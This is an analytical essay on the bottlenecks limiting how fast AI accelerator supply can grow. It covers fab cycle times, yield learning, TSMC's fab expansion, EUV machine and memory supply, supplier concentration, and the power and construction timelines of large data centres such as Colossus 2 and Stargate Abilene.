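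If an AI designed a much better accelerator today, the wafers already in production would still become the old one. Storing half-made wafers can partly solve this problem. Pericom, a maker of simpler chips, used to do this and could turn the stored wafers into any of several products in as little as five weeks, because those products shared their lower layers. An accelerator company can do something similar when it only has to correct the wiring, but a new architecture has to start from a blank wafer.

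### Rushing one order

A customer in a hurry can ask for a priority lot, often called a hot lot, which goes to the front of the queue at each machine. GizChina (2026) reported in January that, according to a JPMorgan analysis, TSMC's customers were paying up to double the usual price for hot lots.

Moving one lot ahead doesn't increase the amount of work the machines do, so other lots wait longer. Suppose a tenth of the wafers in the four-month fab get priority and finish in a month and a half. With the same output and the same 400,000 wafers in process, the average has to stay at four months. The remaining wafers therefore take (4 − 0.1 × 1.5) / 0.9, or about 4.3 months, a delay of about eight days. If half the wafers had priority and still finished in a month and a half, the rest would take six and a half months. In practice, that many priority lots would queue behind one another. The average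 time may also rise, because a fab sometimes keeps a machine idle so that it is free when a priority lot arrives.

Priority therefore helps AI companies most while AI chips are a small part of a fab's work. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators used only about 10% of the wafers from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre families in 2025. But SemiAnalysis expects, in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, that AI will account for 86% of the 3-nanometre output in 2027. A rushed AI order would then mostly move ahead of other AI orders. One laboratory could get its chips before its rivals, but the world's supply of AI chips would arrive no sooner.

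### Yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50% to 85% for dies made on advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end because a bigger area is more likely to contain a fatal flaw. Packaging causes further losses: the established form of CoWoS succeeds 95% to 99% of the time, and each failure also wastes the working processors and memory in the package.

If a wafer holds 60 large dies, each accelerator uses two, and packaging yield is 97%, a die yield of 50% gives about 15 accelerators per wafer. A die yield of 85% gives about 25, from the same machines in the same time. Memory stacks are especially prone to low yields because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers succeeded 99% of the time, only 89% of stacks would work. TrendForce reported in 2024 that the yield of HBM was 20% to 30% below that of ordinary memory.

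Engineers raise yield by finding out what goes wrong, changing a setting and running more wafers. Inspection catches some flaws within days, but a fault in an early layer may show up only when probes test the finished wafer. A fab can try many settings in each round, but if each round depends on the results of the last, it can complete only three full rounds a year at 120 days per run.

Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that fabs reached a commercial yield within three to six months of tape-out on older processes, but take about a year on advanced ones. According to DRAMeXchange, memory makers needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields on earlier generations of HBM. How quickly yields improve can change, however. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports TSMC's claim that yield on its 2-nanometre process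 is improving faster than it did on the previous one, even though the transistor is more complex.

Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to begin mass production in 2027, is building its business around getting wafers through the fab faster. It processes wafers one at a time at every step, including those where other fabs use batches. Wafers therefore don't wait for a batch to fill, and engineers can change a setting from one wafer to the next and learn from each. Rapidus promises a cycle time of 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots. That would allow seven rounds of learning a year, or 24 if every round were urgent.

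The evidence for these promises is still thin. Slides by Ishimaru, of Rapidus, show simulated cuts in cycle time of about 40% from processing wafers singly and 60% when lots are also limited to 13 wafers, but the simulation comes from a conference in 2000. Rapidus did get working 2-nanometre transistors 12 days after its first lot entered the line, according to Converge Digest (2025). That is fast, but test transistors need far less wiring than a complete processor, and the new fab had hardly any queues. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* adds that some tools handle fewer wafers per hour when they process them singly, which raises costs and could even lengthen the cycle. Rapidus had not published a yield figure when Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* appeared in 2026.

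### Faster masks, slightly faster machines

In 2024, Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported that moving mask computation from ordinary processors to GPUs made it 40 to 60 times faster. Generative AI then doubled that speed by proposing a nearly correct mask for conventional software to finish.

In an earlier announcement, reposted by Moomoo as *NVIDIA, ASML, TSMC and Synopsys set foundation for next generation*, Nvidia said a mask that used to take two weeks could be ready overnight. This saves time once per design, before the first wafer starts, and the saving equals about 7% of the six or seven months that follow.

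The gain also looks smaller when cost is included. In June 2026, Nvidia reported that the same software improved cost effectiveness or cycle time at TSMC by 20% to 50%. The 2024 figures measure speed on particular calculations, while the newer one measures what TSMC gets for the same total spending.

McKinsey associates AI with 3% to 5% higher throughput of fab equipment, measured in wafers processed, in selected uses. AI can help a fab return a failed machine to service sooner or run fewer test wafers, but films still grow on each wafer at the same speed. If a machine already does useful work for 90% of the day, eliminating all lost time would increase its output by only 11%. SEMI's *From Hype to Impact* (2025), a white paper from the chip industry's trade association, forecasts gains of up to 20% in yield and machine uptime if fabs overcome common problems in adopting AI.

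Wang points out that a 5% gain at one machine may not help the fab, because another machine may be the bottleneck. A 5% gain at the bottleneck, however, can shorten cycle time by more than 5%. In the queueing example, a fab running at 95% of capacity that became 5% faster throughout would then run at about 90%, and its cycle time would fall by 41% with no loss of output. Or it could start 5% more wafers, with the same queues as before. While chips are scarce, most fabs will probably choose the extra wafers.

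### How much a very capable AI could save

TSMC already uses GPUs to schedule work, machine learning to keep thousands of process steps consistent, and image recognition to find tiny defects. A much more capable AI could predict breakdowns and coordinate every lot in the building, which would lower v in the queueing formula. Halving v at 95% of capacity would shorten the cycle time by the same 41%, without faster machines.

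Packaging and testing would still take weeks even if wafer processing became much faster. If processing took 50 days, as Rapidus promises, instead of 120, the whole sequence would take 16 to 19 weeks instead of 26 to 29. If processing took 15 days, it would be eight times as fast, but the whole sequence would still take 11 to 14 weeks, only a little over twice as fast, with packaging and testing taking up most of that time. Those stages surely contain queues too, so an AI that managed all the factories together could do better. The memory makers would also have to speed up, or a shortage of HBM would hold up the processors.

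The larger opportunity may be in yield learning, where a more skilled experimenter needs fewer experiments. Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* describes engineers testing process changes on virtual models and using virtual metrology, which estimates a wafer's properties from machine data instead of measuring them. TSMC's chemistry simulations for new materials run 50 times faster on GPUs, on average. Guerrero (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Neural Networks Enable Real-Time Semiconductor Manufacturing Optimization*, trained a neural network to design masks 15 times faster than rigorous simulation, with errors below one nanometre on 60% of the patterns. That work was all done in simulation, and no one printed the masks on a wafer.

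The main uncertainty is how far simulation can replace test wafers. The basic physics is well understood, but yield also depends on dirt, worn parts and small differences between supposedly identical machines. An AI can learn about those only from data the fab produces. Current gains are modest. Approving a process change normally takes nine to 12 months, and McKinsey estimates that AI can cut that time by up to 20%, or about two months.

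A far better AI might still need one full run to confirm that its changes work. If engineers now need three rounds of 120 days to reach a good yield, an AI that got everything right the first time would need only one, cutting the time from about a year to four months. In a fab with a 50-day cycle, that one round would take less than two months. The gain from better yield is also limited. Raising the die yield from 70% to 100% would provide 43% more chips from the same wafers. After that, a fab running at full capacity would need more machines to make more chips of the same design.

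## Building new chip factories and the machines inside them

TSMC can make some extra wafers without building a new fab. In 2026 it converted machines in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre process, where capacity was scarcer, moved work between processes and got more wafers out of its existing lines, according to *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It also planned to close two old fabs and use their space to support newer chips. Such measures are faster than construction, but they can add only so much output. A machine converted to 3-nanometre work no longer makes 5-nanometre chips, which brought in 36% of TSMC's wafer revenue at the time. Companies have to build new fabs and fill them with machines to multiply the world's output of AI chips, as the chip-production loop requires.

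### From empty land to full production

A fab needs a large site, a steady supply of electricity and a lot of water, and the company has to get permits before work starts. Builders then put up the shell, which has a clean room at its centre. Filters remove nearly all the dust from the clean room's air, and a heavy floor protects the machines from vibration. Pipes around the room carry purified water, gases and chemicals.

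The company orders its machines while the building is still going up, or earlier, because toolmakers have waiting lists. When the clean room is ready, crews install and adjust the machines. Engineers then qualify the fab by running test wafers through the complete process until the chips are as good as those from a working fab. Each full run takes about four months. Output then climbs over a year or more as more machines arrive and yield improves.

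TSMC's schedules give an idea of how long all this takes. In October 2026 the company announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which is to start production in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). 张's *台积电法说会* gives the latest dates for the other 3-nanometre fabs.

| TSMC fab | Earlier milestone | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Construction began in 2021 | Late 2024 | Over three years |
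| Arizona, second | Building complete by April 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | At least 15 months |
| Tainan, first added fab | Announced by April 2026 | First half of 2027 | 9–14 months |
| Tainan, second added fab | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 | 15–20 months |
| Japan, second | 3-nanometre plan announced by April 2026 | 2028 | 21–32 months |

The Tainan figures probably understate the full time, since TSMC may have started preparing the land before it told investors. Both fabs also join an existing complex, where TSMC already has utilities and trained staff and its engineers can copy a process that runs nearby. The first Arizona fab had none of these advantages. In these cases, a fab took about a year and a half to two years in Taiwan and three to four years in the United States, but part of the gap comes from comparing an existing site with a new one.

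TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026, was still installing machines in October, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Even if the building had taken no time to construct, the fab would have needed more than a year to reach that point.

Production also takes time to reach full output after it starts. TSMC began high-volume production on its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. The process accounted for 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

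All of these fabs use a process that TSMC has already developed. Introducing a new process takes much longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity for it and ramp up production. A14, the successor to the 2-nanometre generation, is due in volume in 2028. Its chips should run 10% to 15% faster than 2-nanometre chips at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. These gains are useful but far smaller than a doubling, so over two or three years a chipmaker can add more computing power by building more fabs that use an existing process than by waiting for the next one.

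### TSMC's twenty fabs

TSMC used to build four or five fabs at a time. In September 2026 its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, told an industry conference that it was building 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and that this still wasn't enough to meet demand, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026).

Reports of the total differ, but "nearly 20" is the better figure. After TSMC's October earnings call, 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* gave it as nearly 25, and so does the summary at the top of 张's article. But in the transcript further down that article, Wei says nearly 20 and repeats the same breakdown, 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas, which adds up to 18 or 19. The 13 in Taiwan include packaging plants, and TSMC plans to build them over several years, so the count doesn't mean that twenty wafer fabs will open together.

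Demand grew faster than TSMC could plan for it. At the end of 2025 the company estimated how many machines it would need to buy for 2026. One quarter later the estimate was 1.5 times as high, and by July it was 1.9 times as high. A Korean news report, *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026), gives 1.25 instead of 1.5 for the first quarter, but the same figure for July.

Planned investment rose much less. In January TSMC expected to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. It raised the range to $60–64 billion in July and left it there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The midpoint rose 15%, compared with 90% for the machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* notes that the number of machines and their cost don't seem to move together.

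One explanation is that TSMC's extra machines are cheaper than average, perhaps because many of them are for packaging. Another is that TSMC can't get most of them in 2026 and so won't pay for them until later. Its spending so far fits the second explanation somewhat better. TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, for a total of $40.6 billion. To reach even the bottom of its range, it would have to spend over $19 billion in the last quarter, more than in any of the other three. Analysts also expect spending to grow. 张 cites an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with UBS forecasting as much as $90 billion.

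In 2026 TSMC also departed from its usual practice by adding 3-nanometre fabs more than three years after that process entered production. It normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches the planned level. It also normally keeps its land in Taiwan for the newest generation, because the engineers who develop a process need to be close to the fab that first runs it. TSMC committed another $100 billion to Arizona, which Wei thought would pay for at least four more fabs, and by October it had sent a team to look at sites in Texas.

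### What slows the expansion

TSMC mentions a shortage of equipment more often than any other shortage. At the company's annual meeting in June, Wei said it couldn't get enough equipment for advanced chips. Taipei Times reporter Lisa Wang (2026) writes in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that the equipment makers blamed component shortages at their own suppliers. Six weeks later TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion plans, because TSMC prepares capacity with its equipment makers well in advance. By October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply.

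These statements are more compatible than they seem, because a company that plans with its suppliers accounts for their limits. Huang could then be confident of carrying out the plan, even though Wei would have built more if he could have bought more machines.

A factory also needs people to build and run it. 박 reports that TSMC named skilled construction workers as one of its difficulties, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Taiwanese report, also cites a lack of workers and tools. In June, Wei said that TSMC's biggest shortage was talent and that he also worried about water, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's chip industry has complained for years about shortages of power, labour and land.

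A very capable AI would ease only some of these shortages. It could do much of the work of process engineers, who study data from the machines and decide what to change, and it could help one experienced engineer supervise several fabs. It could also schedule thousands of deliveries and find mistakes in the building plans before construction starts. It couldn't do physical work such as welding pipes without robots, and it couldn't prevent droughts that reduce the water supply for fabs in Taiwan.

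Uncertainty about future demand also limits how quickly new fabs are built. A fab costs billions of dollars and earns nothing for years, so TSMC has to estimate how much of today's demand will still exist when the fab opens. Wei said he believed every customer, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three AI companies each expect to win most of the same market, their orders add up to more chips than the market will need. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and sends staff to check that customers' data centres are being built. AsiaAI.FYI warns that companies may over-order machines during the shortage and be left with too many if demand falls.

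This caution matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Fabs that open in 2028 reflect what chipmakers believed in 2026. If AI companies expect a sudden jump in the value of compute but chipmakers don't, the fabs won't be ready when it comes, even though it was physically possible to build them in time. Wei does expect strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he allows for a dip before then.

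### EUV machines

The machines in a fab come from factories with bottlenecks of their own. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, is the clearest example.

A laser produces the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off extreme ultraviolet. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses to guide it through a vacuum. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. ASML can't build more machines than Zeiss can supply with mirrors, and Zeiss needs specialised equipment and skilled people to make more mirrors.

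ASML sold about 50 EUV machines a year between 2023 and 2025. In July 2026 it announced that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028, as an analyst mentioned on TSMC's call the next day. Chipmakers must then install and qualify the extra machines in their fabs. If this takes as long as in Arizona, many of the chips the machines print will not appear until 2029 or later.

Whether 50 machines a year is a lot or a little depends on how many machines AI needs. Data-centre companies measure their growth in gigawatts of electrical power, so a useful figure is the number of EUV machines that have to work for a year to print the chips for one gigawatt. The number of machines is

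machines = (wafers × EUV exposures per wafer) / (wafers exposed per hour × hours worked)

The inputs below are round numbers, chosen to give a rough estimate. Each accelerator has two processor dies and eight memory stacks of 12 layers, like recent Nvidia products. Each processor die accounts for two kilowatts of the data centre's power, including its share of memory, networking and cooling. A wafer holds 60 processor dies, of which 70% work.

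| | Processors | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dies for one gigawatt | 500,000 | 24 million |
| Working dies per wafer | 42 | 400 |
| Wafers | 11,900 | 60,000 |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 20 | 5 |
| Total exposures | 238,000 | 300,000 |

A machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time makes about 790,000 exposures a year. The 538,000 exposures in the table would therefore occupy about 0.7 of a machine. Data centres also need ordinary processors, network chips and other memory, which might bring the total to one machine per gigawatt. If instead only half the processor dies work, each accounts for only 1.5 kilowatts, and the machine exposes only 75 wafers an hour, the total is about two machines per gigawatt. It would be higher still if the supporting chips use more wafers than assumed here.

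At one or two machines per gigawatt, the 50 machines ASML sells in a year could print another 25 to 50 gigawatts of AI chips every year for as long as they last, if all of them were used for AI. EUV supply therefore leaves room for a large expansion, but much less room for a sudden one. Suppose AI companies were installing 20 gigawatts a year and wanted to install 200. The additional 180 gigawatts would take 180 to 360 machines, or between four and seven years of ASML's sales at the recent rate. ASML couldn't double its output immediately, but even if it did, the wait would be about two to four years.

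Fabs can make more AI chips sooner by switching existing machines over from phone and computer chips, but the capacity left to switch is shrinking fast. If AI takes most of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, little of that process's capacity will remain to be switched.

ASML could also make each machine faster, for example with a brighter light source, and a very capable AI might find ways to do so. But chipmakers adopt new kinds of lithography machine slowly. The next type, High-NA EUV, prints finer patterns, and ASML delivered the first one to Intel at the end of 2023. According to 张, TSMC plans to start using the machines in 2030, when Wei expects them to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. That would be over six years after the first delivery. This timing is a commercial choice, and TSMC could move sooner, but its engineers would still have to learn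 how the machine behaves before using it on customers' wafers.

### Memory and packaging

Memory makers have to go through the same stages as TSMC and buy EUV machines from the same company. In the example above, a gigawatt takes five times as many memory wafers as processor wafers, because every accelerator contains 96 memory dies and only two processors. Memory wafers are simpler and need fewer EUV exposures, but they still have to pass through thousands of other machines in a clean room. Making ten times as many accelerators would require many new memory fabs.

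The two industries also depend on each other. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory sits on a base die that controls it, and TSMC makes some of these dies on its 3-nanometre process. Memory makers therefore compete with Nvidia and Google for the same wafers.

Memory companies have a strong incentive to make more chips. Wei told analysts in July that he envied one memory company's gross margin of 86%, meaning it keeps 86 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs. The shortage continues despite that incentive, which suggests that clean rooms, machines and qualification limit how fast production can grow.

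Packaging lines are easier to build than fabs because their finest wiring is much coarser than a transistor and they don't need EUV. TSMC still ran short of them. In July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or roughly $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and a few other items. Wei even welcomed Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T, because customers who can package their chips elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC.

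Larger accelerators make the problem worse. A lithography machine can print an area of about 26 by 33 millimetres at once, and packaging companies measure their packages in multiples of that area. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing others of nine and 14 times. It builds them on round wafers 30 centimetres across, each of which holds a dozen square packages of the current size, covering almost three quarters of the wafer. A square package of 14 times the area would be 11 centimetres wide, so only three would fit, covering half the wafer. TSMC is therefore working on a method called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels, which waste less at the edges. Changing the format also requires new machines and another round of qualification.

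### How few suppliers there are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step of the AI supply chain is. The economist used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities calculate by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A single supplier gives 10,000 and four equal ones give 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

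| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies, the largest with 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| Most advanced processors | Fabs in Taiwan, 92% | – |
| Silicon wafers | Five companies, 90% | – |
| Fab equipment as a whole | Five companies, 70% | – |

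Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. That number is 2.4 for memory, 1.2 for packaging and nearly nine for makers of AI models, whose shares are measured by usage on one popular platform. Some of the shares are less certain than they appear in the table. Taiwan's 92%, for example, is based on 2021 work by Khan and colleagues, before TSMC made any chips in Arizona, so the current share may be lower.

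Akimitsu argues that a sole supplier could do more harm by cutting off supply than by raising its price. When an input's price rises, the product's cost rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. The paper's main example is gallium, a metal used in some chips, of which China produces 99%. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip less than 1% more expensive. But if no gallium arrived, the factory couldn't make the chip. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States the following year.

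The argument applies to growth as well as to embargoes. When many companies make a product, some usually have spare capacity, and others can enter the market. With one supplier, output grows only as fast as that company expands. Companies in a supply chain also tend to expand one after another, because each waits for firm orders. TSMC orders more machines once its customers commit, ASML then orders more mirrors, and Zeiss then buys the equipment to make them. If each company took a year to increase its output and started only when it received the order, a three-company chain would need three years.

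Better coordination could remove much of that delay, and AI might be good at it. If all three companies acted on the same forecast on the same day, the chain would take one year. But they would have to trust the forecast, and someone would have to bear the loss if it was wrong.

### New chipmakers

AI companies that can't buy enough chips could try to manufacture their own. Several, including OpenAI and Google, already design chips, but they still send the designs to TSMC or another established manufacturer.

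Elon Musk has gone furthest with Terafab, a very large chip factory that was still only a plan in October 2026. Musk's side was then in talks with TSMC. Wei described Terafab as a customer that intended to build a fab, and said the talks covered whether TSMC could use the capacity. He was open to different forms of cooperation but insisted that TSMC would have to operate the factory.

If TSMC gets its way, Terafab will be more like another TSMC site backed by Musk's money than a new chipmaker. It could still add to the world's chip supply, because Musk's companies are used to building large plants quickly and TSMC knows how to run a fab. But the project would buy its machines from the same toolmakers as TSMC's other twenty sites, so in the first few years it might mostly change who gets them.

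Wei believes newcomers have no shortcut. A customer who switches to another manufacturer has to learn its process, design for it, try out test chips and wait for capacity, which in his experience takes about five years. Wei has an obvious interest in customers believing this, but the record of Rapidus supports him. Its founders set it up in 2022 with strong government backing and technology from IBM, so it did not have to invent its first process from nothing. Even if it starts mass production in 2027 as planned, it will have taken five years.

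TSMC's established rivals also add little capacity in the short run. Most of Samsung's fabs make memory, and it built processor capacity slowly, according to the German journalist Rißka in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*. Its new fab in Texas was due to start delivering chips in 2027. When Korean media suggested that Samsung might catch up with TSMC in ten years, TSMC's Wei replied that Samsung had set itself the same goal twenty years earlier. Intel put off much of its own expansion.

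Unlike Terafab, Samsung and Intel have thousands of engineers who have already brought advanced fabs into production. An AI that could supply that experience to anyone would lower the barrier for new entrants more than money has so far. But it would first have to learn from data that is mostly held by TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which have little reason to share it with a future competitor.

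## Installing chips: data centres and electricity

A new accelerator can't do any work until a data centre has space for it, about two kilowatts of electricity for the chip and its share of the server, and enough cooling to remove the same amount of heat. The largest data centres running in late 2026 took 15 to 29 months to reach a gigawatt after the land was cleared, but getting electricity to a new site can take several years more.

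### From a field to a running cluster

A developer needs land near a high-capacity power line or a gas pipeline, and permission to build on it. A site that burns gas also needs an air permit. The developer asks the local utility for a grid connection early, because the utility has to study whether its network can carry the extra load and may have to build new lines first. Electricity arrives at high voltage, so the site needs a substation (a yard of transformers and switches) to lower it.

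Meanwhile, builders lay the foundations and put up the building. Once the roof is on, crews install cables, backup generators and cooling. Then the racks arrive, cabinets the size of a large refrigerator that hold the accelerators. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), by 2027 one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. It can also weigh more than a pick-up truck. An AI data centre's power draw can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so many sites also need batteries to protect the equipment and the grid.

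Technicians connect the racks with optical fibre, and engineers test the whole cluster under load. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to a working building, unless satellite images show that power or cooling is still missing. The racks can go in faster. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and by late September the first building was running with about 50,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

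The building and the power supply can go ahead at the same time, but full testing has to wait for both. In simplified form, the total time is

T = max(b + f, g) + t

Here b is the time to construct the building, f the time to fit it out and install racks, g the time to get electricity, and t the time for final testing. Suppose construction takes 11 months, fitting out takes four and testing takes one. If power arrives after a year, the site is ready in 16 months. If power takes three years, the site is ready in 37 months, even if construction takes half as long.

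### How long electricity takes

In Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped accepting requests because it had too many. Worldwide, projects with a combined capacity of over 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, though that figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Some requests come from what GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) calls "phantom data centers", whose developers reserve power without firm plans to build.

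A country can have enough electricity and still be unable to deliver it to a particular town. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that high-voltage lines sometimes take longer to complete than the power plants they serve, because they need permits and land along the whole route. In parts of West London, where data centres had used up much of the local capacity, some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection.

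Developers who don't want to wait can generate their own power, usually from gas, but then they have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking bookings for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In one quarter it shipped three gigawatts and signed up another 20. Its two main rivals also have backlogs, which Jaffe (2026) puts at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi's large turbines.

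GE Vernova had planned to reach a capacity of 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly six years; at the rate of three gigawatts a quarter, it would take almost ten. But in October 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no reason to expand further, according to Utility Dive's *Prolec Acquisition*. Cleanview traces this caution to the early 2000s, when turbine makers expanded for a boom in gas power that soon collapsed. By November 2026 turbine orders had slowed a little, judging by Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*, but the queue was still years long.

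The table combines these figures with the lead times in *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's 2026 report. The building time comes from Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the first seven buildings had roofs about 11 months after land clearing began.

| Step | Time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in Northern Virginia | The utility's study and any new lines |
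| Large gas turbines | About 5 years, up to 7 for the most efficient plants | A place in the manufacturer's queue |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | A decision on the site's size and voltage |
| Building, up to the roof | About 1 year | Land and permits |
| Fitting out, racks and network | About 5 months | The roof, then power and cooling |

Anyone who started from nothing in late 2026 and ordered everything through the usual channels would therefore finish the building long before it had power. The fastest projects avoided this delay by getting electricity outside those channels or by securing it before construction began.

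### Four sites compared

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the progress of large AI data centres. It measures their size by IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other losses add about 20% to IT power at sites run by companies such as Amazon and 40% elsewhere, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The dates below for sites reaching one gigawatt count this extra power.

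| Site | Work began | First large cluster running | One gigawatt in total | IT power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | September 2024 (4 months) | – | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2026 (15 months) | 1,246 MW |
| Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) | 1,037 MW |
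| Stargate for OpenAI, Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) | 824 MW |

Some of the dates are estimates. For example, Epoch AI inferred several opening dates in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* from the state of the roofs and generators. It expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory. The site had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs running in just over four months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Because the factory was already standing, xAI skipped the stage that took Amazon 11 months. Cleanview found that the site started up four months after the first mobile gas generators arrived, without waiting for the substations that later brought in grid power.

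xAI repeated the method on a larger scale with Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse in Memphis and, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, an old power plant site that still had its high-voltage lines. It filled the power plant site with gas turbines, many of them rented. Mississippi regulators let the company run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Computing capacity then doubled in April 2026 and again in June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

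Abilene was a new build, with thousands of people working around the clock. Its first two buildings could run on a 2022 substation that the owners enlarged in 2024. The site's own 360-megawatt gas plant was finished only in January 2026, according to Cleanview, four months after the first building opened, so the fastest part of the project relied little on the new turbines. The later buildings, which needed more power than the old substation could supply, fell behind. The completion date on the permits for the third and fourth buildings was March 2026, but Epoch AI thinks they began running in late May. In its *Changelog*, Epoch AI also moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

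Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt three months before xAI's turbine-powered Colossus 2. Cleanview concludes that "grid power, not jet engines, delivered the first gigawatt data center." But work on New Carlisle had started a year earlier, so Colossus 2 took ten months less from the start of work. That comparison favours xAI, because xAI began with a warehouse and the table leaves out the time Amazon must have spent arranging its grid connection before construction began.

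Even so, companies have built large data centres faster than many people expected. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build. It expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to be complete in late 2029 or 2030, but now estimates 2028.

### How many accelerators a gigawatt can run

SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which Epoch AI cites, makes it possible to work this out for recent chips. One cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and their servers draw 220 megawatts:

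220,000 kW / 110,000 = 2 kW per accelerator

Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power rose by 251 megawatts when this cluster came online, so network equipment and other computers bring the figure to about 2.3 kilowatts. Cooling and other losses add between 20% and 40%, for a total of 2.7 to 3.2 kilowatts. One gigawatt of total power can therefore run

1,000,000 kW / 3.2 kW ≈ 310,000 to 1,000,000 kW / 2.7 kW ≈ 370,000 accelerators

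The earlier estimate of EUV machines assumed four kilowatts per accelerator, or 250,000 accelerators per gigawatt. With the Memphis figures, making the accelerators for one gigawatt would occupy an EUV machine for most of a year instead of 0.7 of a year. With the supporting chips included, the total is still within the range of one to two machines.

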